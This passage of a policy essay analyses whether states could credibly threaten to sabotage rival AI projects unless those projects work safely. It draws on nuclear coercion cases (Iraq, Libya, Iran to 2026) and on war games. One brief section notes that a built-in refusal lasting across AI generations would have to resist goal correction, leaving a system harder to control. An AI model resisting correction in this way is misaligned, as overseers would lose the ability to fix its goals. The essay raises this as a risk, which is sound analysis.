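Parity also has problems. The coercer could hold its rival back indefinitely by making no progress itself. Roussel and colleagues also found that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly tied. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. Two governments could therefore each honestly believe that the other was ahead.

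Another option is to share what the AI produces. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, comes close to proposing a threat that depends on safety and has rewards attached. States that broke agreed safety and security standards could lose access to chips and, in extreme cases, face military action by a coalition of states that complied. States that followed the standards might get early access to commercial AI products. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike, which he thinks happens partly because no such standards exist. That distinction holds if the coercer is worried about safety, but a state that feared domination might strike however clear the standards were.

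Shared access would reduce the fear of domination only if the coercer could count on keeping it. An AI's owner can cut off a foreign customer within minutes. A coercer with its own copy of the model would be much more secure, but then two governments would have to keep a dangerous system under control instead of one, and few projects would agree to hand over a copy.

The coercer could also ask for limits on military use, such as a ban on using the AI to design weapons. The project could still earn money from its AI, so complying would cost it much less than halting. Something like the proposed AI cartel might make military systems easier to recognise. But Patell and Guest note that an AI doing general research could produce inventions with military uses. A government could also drop the limits once nobody was strong enough to punish it.

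Any extra condition would need its own penalty, so that a project already too far ahead would still have a reason to be careful.

### Demonstrating restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* is the most thorough attempt to find promises that would still hold after a shift in power. In it, Patell and Guest treat the United States as the state that others fear. They define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as choosing not to trample even when it would be easy.

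They identify two obstacles. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and even well-meaning leaders may think differently once domination is possible.

#### Costly signals

A state can try to prove its good intentions by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal.

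| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Domination may be worth more than a good reputation |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | An aggressive state would pay too |
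| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | The assets may be worth too little |

A mathematical model shows why spending money up front does little to prove that a state is restrained. An aggressive state wants to avoid a preventive attack at least as much as a restrained one does, because it also plans to dominate its rivals once its AI is ready. It will therefore pay whatever a restrained state would pay.

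Tying hands works in the basic model only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination. Aggressive and restrained states then both make and keep the promise, so the rival can rely on it without ever learning which kind of state it faces.

Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States trampled a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To take them back by force, the United States would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. The host could also disconnect the chips if the project refused a safety inspection, so the same arrangement might support both promises.

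#### Foreclosure guarantees

A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling impossible or nearly impossible. The United States might build AI that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, or that refused to help with it even on its owner's orders. A rival that was sure the guarantee worked would have no reason to fear American AI, however powerful.

Nobody can yet build such a guarantee. Developers can't make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret system lacked the restriction. Each AI that helped design its successor would also have to pass on the restriction.

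That last requirement could make AI less safe. Researchers generally want to be able to correct an AI's goals in case they made a mistake. A restriction that lasted through many generations would have to resist such changes. The United States might therefore reassure its rivals that it would not dominate them by building a system that was harder for anyone to control.

#### What the United States could do sooner

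Patell and Guest also suggest more modest steps. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave. Congress could tighten its oversight of first strikes and covert action. Exceptions in the law may let a president keep a covert operation from most of the relevant committees indefinitely, and closing those gaps would make it harder to violate a rival's sovereignty in secret.

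Some of these steps could backfire. For instance, if the Pentagon published special rules for weapons invented by AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were coming.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that promises of restraint can work. They write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and that states in general cannot trust such promises from their rivals. Patell and Guest object that this argument ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately.

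The disagreement depends partly on how certain the rival already is that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage and would use it to trample the rival. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not be enough if the rival were convinced of this. But a real rival might doubt that such an advantage was possible, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would use it that way.

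If Chinese leaders think each of these has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, they see a 34% chance of domination. In the earlier example, a coercer with little to lose from attacking would attack even a careful project if this chance was above 27%, so it would attack here. If American restraint lowered only the last figure, from 70% to 50%, the chance of domination would fall to just under 25%, and the coercer would spare the careful project. A coercer that was certain of the first two points would be much harder to satisfy, because it would have to see at least a 73% chance that the United States would hold back.

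The promise may not have to last forever. If China expected to catch up within five years, it would need to trust the United States only until then.

### How realistic the fear of domination is

The fear behind these calculations may be exaggerated. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. To escape deterrence, a state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

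An attacker launching a first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. The defender could make the task harder with decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate defender could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country or release them from underwater drones near its ports.

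Fearon also does not think rapid economic growth would give a state much military power over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

If Fearon is right, hardly any AI would be decisive against the United States or China. State B in the earlier example could still defend its share after A finished its AI, so it would have less reason to attack first. This contradicts Tan, whose model assumes that the state that comes second in the race to AGI ends up with almost nothing. But Fearon's argument offers little reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons. It also doesn't rule out AGI helping a state seize less vital territory, and Fearon takes no position on whether people might lose control of AI.

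Delaney is more worried, and thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A reader who had spent time on the question replied that the chance was below 10%.

Leaders may act on a mistaken fear as readily as on a justified one. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher and another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how quickly it arrives or what it can actually do. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

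China has shown little sign of such fear so far. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Delaney notes that influential people there seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies make the breakthroughs, then copy them and put them to better use. A government with that plan would have little reason to wreck the projects it was copying.

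*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general.

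A coercer may choose sabotage because it hopes to avoid a war, so a low chance of war doesn't rule out sabotage. The finding about monopolies also raises a problem for safety-conditional threats, because a state that already had AGI could demand safety tests from everyone else and use any failure as an excuse to protect its lead. It would have the most reason to break its promise to leave safe projects alone when a rival passed every test.

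If domination began to seem unlikely, the coercer's promise would be easier to believe, but its threat might not be. In the example where an attack costs 40, a coercer that thinks the chance of domination is below 32% leaves even careless projects alone.

### Reassurance and resilience instead of threats

If the fear of domination is the main problem, states might do better to reduce it than to threaten each other. Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack on an AI project into three approaches:

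- **Protect and preempt:** make an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by hardening data centres or by disabling the attacker's weapons first.
- **Threaten and respond:** make an attack too costly by threatening retaliation, which is difficult if the attacker can hide its identity.
- **Reassure and reward:** make peace more attractive, for example through joint AI development or by leaving data centres vulnerable on purpose.

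States can combine these approaches, but protecting a project well removes the vulnerability that would reassure a rival. Rewards also depend on promises that a state can break. Mueller thinks they work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves well, and he expects reassurance between the United States and China to be difficult for now. One of his easier suggestions is that the leading state avoid exaggerating what AGI could do in war, but AI companies have good reason to exaggerate because it attracts investors.

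Mazarr would replace threats of sabotage with mutual restraint and resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch its rivals' progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other dangers that AI could make worse. Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, with no single step giving one country total dominance. He thinks MAIM would not deter a state that expected to reach superintelligence before anyone could attack, because superintelligence would let it prevent the attack. Such a state would have a strong reason to hurry.

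*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar for the United States. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new weapons that its rivals built with AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, not to win the race or slow it down.

The exposure model gives a rough comparison of how these approaches would affect a project's safety work.

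| | Months of safety work | Overall chance of causing an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Progress-triggered threat | 3.3 | 8.9% |
| Believable promise not to attack | 8.5 | 6.0% |
| No threat, and losing the race is half as bad | 12 | 2.8% |
| 12-month safety standard, promise believed | 12 | 2.8% |
| 12-month safety standard, promise not believed at all | 3.3 | 8.9% |

A promise not to attack removes the rush that a sabotage threat would cause, but the project still hurries because of its rivals. Mazarr's plan would not necessarily change that, since it calls for continued investment to keep up. If reassurance also persuaded rivals to slow down, so that their hazard fell from 2% to 1% a month, the project would do 11.8 months of safety work and its overall chance of causing an accident would fall to 3.8%.

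Resilience can help more because a state that expects to survive coming second is less afraid of losing and can spend longer on tests. In the model, a project whose leaders think losing would be only half as bad does as much safety work as one under a believable 12-month standard. Different numbers would change the exact match but not remove the effect. Unlike a threat, resilience doesn't restrain a project whose leaders don't care about accidents.

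The effect of resilience also depends on what a state protects. A coercer that protects its own nuclear submarines and power grid has less to fear from a rival's AI and can more easily spare a careful project, but a target that hardens its data centres weakens a safety-conditional threat.

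## Evidence from nuclear programmes and war games

The closest real cases to a safety-conditional threat against an AI project are threats against nuclear weapons programmes. Governments had to decide whether to give up a valuable technical project under threat from a rival. In a few cases, recordings and archives show what their leaders said in private.

In each case, the useful evidence is what triggered the threat, whether the target believed that complying would bring relief, and whether its programme then sped up, slowed down or continued in secret.

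### How often coercion works

Pauly cites three counts of American threats, with success rates of 18%, 29% and 31%. The rates differ depending on which threats researchers include and how much a target must concede before they count a threat as a success. The 36% rate for stronger coercers in general covers only compellence.

The measured success rate of economic sanctions depends heavily on the definition of success. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott studied 115 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 1990 and counted 40 as successes, or about 35%. They scored each case on how far the coercer got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 successes and accepted only five, which cut the rate to 4%. He required the target to concede a significant part of what the coercer had demanded, and he rejected any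 case with a more convincing explanation than sanctions. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 of the 40.

None of these rates separates threats that came with a credible assurance from those that did not, but Pauly's case studies do. He divides the history of coercion over Libya's and Iran's nuclear programmes into 14 episodes and rates the credibility of the threat and of the assurance in each. Adding up his ratings gives this pattern.

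| Pauly's rating | Episodes | Full concession | Partial concession | No concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong threat, strong assurance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong threat, weak assurance | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Weak or medium threat | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The pattern fits Pauly's theory well, but it is not an independent test. He knew how each episode ended when he rated it, and 14 episodes from two countries provide much less evidence than 14 separate cases would. He also attributes two of the seven failures to an American wish to remove Libya's government, which left that government nothing to gain by conceding. By his count, states have threatened sanctions or force over nuclear proliferation at least 21 times, so his four countries cover only part of the record.

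### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, because it was close to starting up. Israel had not offered to spare the reactor if Iraq ran it differently, and the reactor was already subject to IAEA inspection. Iraq therefore had reason to conclude that accepting inspectors would not prevent an attack.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq switched from the reactor to enriching uranium, which it could do out of sight. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and the investment from $400 million to $10 billion. Former colleagues have accused Hamza of exaggerating, so the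 figures are uncertain. Braut-Hegghammer finds that the programme was very inefficient, but that a decade after the strike Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Defenders of the strike reply that it closed off the plutonium route and forced Iraq onto a slower one. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and they doubt this would have been the case if Osirak had survived. Saddam Hussein may also have wanted nuclear weapons all along. Hal Brands and David Palkki found in captured Iraqi records that in the late 1970s he was already interested in how a bomb might help him fight Israel. If so, the strike changed Iraq's methods more than its aims. Critics answer that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians or IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt.

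Both sides could be partly right, since the Osirak strike may have delayed an Iraqi bomb while making Iraq work harder and more secretly to get one. Other governments also learned from it to hide their nuclear programmes. According to Pauly, Libya took note of the strike and tried to keep its own enrichment sites secret and mobile.

An AI project might recover more easily than Iraq did. Iraq had to master a different technology, while a project that lost a data centre could continue with the same methods if it had copies of its code and could find more chips.

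### Iraq under inspection, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. This time the coercers told Iraq how to obtain relief. Sanctions would continue until inspectors verified that it had complied.

Recordings of Saddam's meetings, which Pauly uses extensively, show how that incentive failed. Saddam at first ordered his scientists to resume enrichment, but the threat of another attack changed his mind. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed or dismantled most of what it had not declared, along with records that could later have proved it had done so. Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons programmes, told the scientist preparing Iraq's declaration to include only activities that outsiders already knew about.

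By August 1991, Saddam was complaining to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, hoping that the Security Council would then lift the sanctions, but the Council did not. France and Russia wanted to lift them in stages as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to force a decision on the sanctions, then backed down.

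Kamil defected to Jordan in August 1995. Since he could now tell the inspectors almost everything, Iraq had little to protect by staying silent. Iraqi officials put boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. A CIA review in 2004 concluded that Iraq's major concealment operations ended in 1995. But some of the documents described biological weapons work that the inspectors had not suspected, which made them trust Iraq less.

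The promise of relief then became even harder to believe. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that Iraq could end the sanctions by giving up its weapons of mass destruction. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors. Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam that October, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December. Shortly before the bombing, Saddam had told his advisers that Iraq had no banned weapons left, "not even one screw".

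The threat had therefore slowed and then ended the weapons programmes, but Iraq could not prove that they had ended, and its coercers did not believe it. An AI project that quietly fixed a dangerous fault and deleted the evidence could face a similar problem. The case also supports lifting penalties in steps, since Iraq made several real concessions that brought no relief.

Saddam did let inspectors return in November 2002, when an invasion seemed likely, although nobody had given him a better assurance. Pauly accepts that his theory does not explain this. The concession did not prevent the invasion, and President George W. Bush said privately in March 2003 that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left the country.

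### Libya's bargain in 2003

Libya began seeking a nuclear weapon in 1970, soon after Muammar Qaddafi took power. In April 1986, American aircraft bombed Libya in response to a terrorist attack in Berlin. Pauly finds that the nuclear work continued and became more secretive, and that Qaddafi increasingly wanted a bomb to deter the United States.

Stronger threats later had a similar result. Qaddafi feared the United States more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but in late 2001 or early 2002 Libya paid $100 million to $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The seller was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a nuclear smuggling network.

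In 1998, the states coercing Libya began to separate their demands. They offered to lift UN sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. American sanctions would stay in place because of Libya's weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. Libya could therefore see that meeting one demand had brought the relief promised for it.

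Secret talks about the weapons began in March 2003. In October, American and British officials intercepted a ship carrying five containers of centrifuge parts to Libya. They showed Libya privately what they had found instead of announcing it. Libya let a technical team in within two weeks but still concealed much of its nuclear work. In November, the Americans produced a recording of Khan talking to the head of the Libyan programme. During a second visit in December, Libya admitted that it had wanted nuclear weapons and handed over a warhead design.

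Members of the Bush administration said the invasion of Iraq had frightened Qaddafi into giving up his weapons programmes. Pauly thinks fear mattered but was not enough. When American troops captured Saddam in December, Qaddafi hesitated over a deal that was almost complete, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned to reassure him. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up the programmes.

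Libya may also have had less to lose than it seemed. Only nine centrifuges were operating, and Braut-Hegghammer describes the weapons project as more a plan than a programme. A leading AI project that was months from finishing would give up much more by stopping.

The bargain has since become a warning to others. In 2006 Britain and Libya promised in writing not to use force against each other. In 2011, during Libya's civil war, Britain and the United States joined a bombing campaign that helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. The rebels then killed him. Pauly finds that the 2003 bargain barely came up when President Obama and his advisers discussed intervening. They were mainly worried about a massacre of civilians. As with Iran's frozen money in 2023, an unrelated crisis undid the assurance.

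**South Africa** shows how coercion can fail when coercers do not separate their demands. It refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly attributes this to South Africa's belief that conceding on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions while apartheid continued. South Africa secretly built six bombs. It dismantled them as apartheid was ending and its wars with its neighbours were winding down, and joined the treaty in 1991. Because these changes coincided, the case offers little evidence that coercion caused the disarmament.

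### Iran from 2003 to 2026

#### Partial concessions and the 2015 agreement

Iran made some concessions in 2003 without any real assurance. It had a secret plan to build five nuclear warheads, and American troops had just invaded neighbouring Iraq. Pauly says that Iran suspended enrichment and halted the warhead plan, but divided its research into open and hidden parts. He regards this as evidence that a frightening enough threat can work by itself, at least for a while. By early 2006 Iran was enriching uranium again.

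In 2009 President Obama tried a softer approach. He wrote to Iran's supreme leader and held off on new sanctions, but Iran still did not make a deal. The United States and Europe then imposed much harsher penalties, and Iran's economy shrank by 9% between 2012 and 2014.

This time the coercers also tried to make their promise credible. They negotiated over the nuclear programme alone and specified which sanctions they would lift. Congress passed a law that made it hard for opponents to block the deal. The United States also withheld from Israel the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs it needed for an effective attack. Pauly notes that Iran entered serious talks only after the danger of an Israeli strike had receded, which is hard to explain by threats alone.

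Under the July 2015 agreement, Iran removed two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted intrusive inspections. It could continue enriching uranium, but only to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons usually require. In return, it got relief from the nuclear sanctions, and its economy grew by 13.4% in 2016. But many banks and companies stayed away because they feared American fines. Suppliers might similarly be afraid to sell chips to an AI project even after it was allowed to buy them again.

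#### Withdrawal and sabotage

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. It reimposed sanctions and issued 12 demands, most of which had nothing to do with nuclear work. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year and then began to exceed them.

| Date | Event | Iran's highest enrichment level |
|---|---|---|
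| July 2015 | Agreement reached | Limit set at 3.67% |
| July 2019 | A year after sanctions began to return | 4.5% |
| January 2021 | Five weeks after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist | 20% |
| April 2021 | Days after sabotage cut power at the Natanz enrichment plant | 60% |

Hassan Rouhani, Iran's president at the time, described the move to 60% enrichment as a response to the sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel. Iran was also bargaining with Washington over sanctions and may have wanted a stronger position, so the sabotage was probably not the only cause. But it did not make Iran more cautious. After another attack in June 2021 damaged an IAEA camera at a centrifuge workshop, Iran kept inspectors from replacing the cameras there for about six months.

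Stuxnet, a computer worm that began damaging Iranian centrifuges around 2009, is the best-known example of covert sabotage. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis says it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and continued enriching. The attack came with no public demand, so Iran could not have avoided it by complying.

#### The strikes of June 2025 and their aftermath

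Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, two days before the next planned round of talks between Iran and the United States. American aircraft joined in on 22 June. Israel justified the attack mainly by citing Iran's progress towards a bomb.

The bombing came at an especially bad time for inspection. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June and that inspectors planned to visit it the next day. The bombing prevented the visit. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

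The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They therefore slowed at least the visible part of the programme, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about it. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

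A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that strikes in this war also hit nuclear facilities. By mid-November, inspectors had visited only one Iranian nuclear site since June 2025, the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

Iran and its opponents explain the lack of inspections differently. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its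 nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA had to keep what it learned confidential. Iran's ambassador told Iranian state media that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

Iran's argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, but it isn't absurd, because inspectors who reported which equipment had survived would tell an attacker what to bomb next. Refusing inspection after an attack is also much weaker evidence of hostile intent, since a government that only wanted to protect itself might refuse too.

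An attack can also miss the stockpile, because a few hundred kilograms of uranium are much easier to move than an enrichment plant. A trained AI model is even easier to copy and hide, so a coercer that destroyed a data centre might lose track of the model it was most worried about.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Nuclear inspectors can measure how much weapons material a state has. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's 440.9 kg uranium stockpile contained about 265 kg of it, enough for about ten. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. Inspectors of AI projects could count chips, but they have no comparable physical measure of carelessness.

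Nuclear inspectors sometimes have to judge a state's conduct as well as its material, and the Iraqi case suggests that conduct is harder to judge. By the mid-1990s, inspectors were arguing less about material they could see than about what Iraq had done and whether it was telling the truth. AI inspection would probably involve more of these arguments than nuclear inspection does.

The demands also differed, because no coercer in the nuclear cases offered to let a state keep working towards nuclear weapons if it did so safely. Iraq, Libya and South Africa faced demands to give up nuclear weapons, or the option of building them, however carefully they worked. The 2015 agreement with Iran comes closest because it let enrichment continue, but its limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A comparable AI agreement would let a project use weak models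 but forbid it from building stronger ones.

A careful AI project could keep most of what it wanted, so it should be more willing to comply than Libya or Iraq was. But the coercer would have to tolerate the capability it feared, so it might be less willing to keep its promise. Coercers already have a poor record of keeping promises in the nuclear cases, and predictions based on those cases may still overstate their reliability while understating AI projects' willingness to comply.

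In most of these cases, the coercer was also far stronger than the target. Iraq, Libya and Iran could not threaten the American mainland, while China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. A state threatening to sabotage an AI project would be nuclear-armed, but its target probably would be too, which should make success harder still.

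Another problem is that an AI project expecting to finish in two years might not wait to see whether a coercer is trustworthy. Libya gave up its weapons programmes more than five years after its coercers began separating their demands, and in that time it saw them keep one of their promises.

### What war games can add

War games can simulate situations that have never occurred, such as two nuclear powers racing to build superintelligence. In the exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China have often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, reports that both sides usually kept advancing but more slowly, in what he calls a stable dynamic. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or physical strikes halted AI development.

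This supports the view that sabotage delays projects instead of ending them. It may also slightly ease the worry that sabotage makes projects rush. In the exposure model, the rush comes from the danger of losing the project altogether, so sabotage that only lengthened the capability work would not reduce safety work. But Abecassis describes players using sabotage to hold each other back, and does not mention any offer to stop if the other side worked more safely. The games therefore provide little evidence about safety-conditional threats.

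Abecassis calls his sample limited. Suppose he had watched ten games, each a fair and independent test, and sabotage had never halted a project. Sabotage could still have a 25% chance of halting a project in each game, because ten failures in a row would then happen about 6% of the time.

The larger difficulty is that the games are not fair tests of sabotage, because somebody has to decide how much damage an attack does, either in the rules or during play. If the designers believe that sabotage only slows AI projects, the game will produce that result. In *Millennium Challenge*, for example, an American military exercise in 2002, the officer playing the enemy sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next.

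Players also risk nothing when they provoke a rival, and the game ends after a few hours. Using real officials as players helps somewhat. In a 2018 study of 26 war games played by American officials and strategists between 1958 and 1972, Pauly found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none. That matches how American presidents have behaved since 1945, although other explanations would fit both.

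Exercises are better at revealing options and misunderstandings. A team playing China might discover, for example, that the American team had mistaken an ordinary power failure for sabotage, or that nobody had thought about how to call off an attack.

A more useful game would compare different threats directly. Organisers could tell some teams that a rival will attack when their AI reaches a certain level, and others that it will attack only if they skip safety tests or refuse inspectors. They could then measure how many months of safety work each team chose. If choices typically varied by about four months within each group, roughly a dozen games of each kind would usually be enough to detect a five-month difference between the groups. Organisers could also have the rival break its promise in some games and see whether teams in later rounds still complied.
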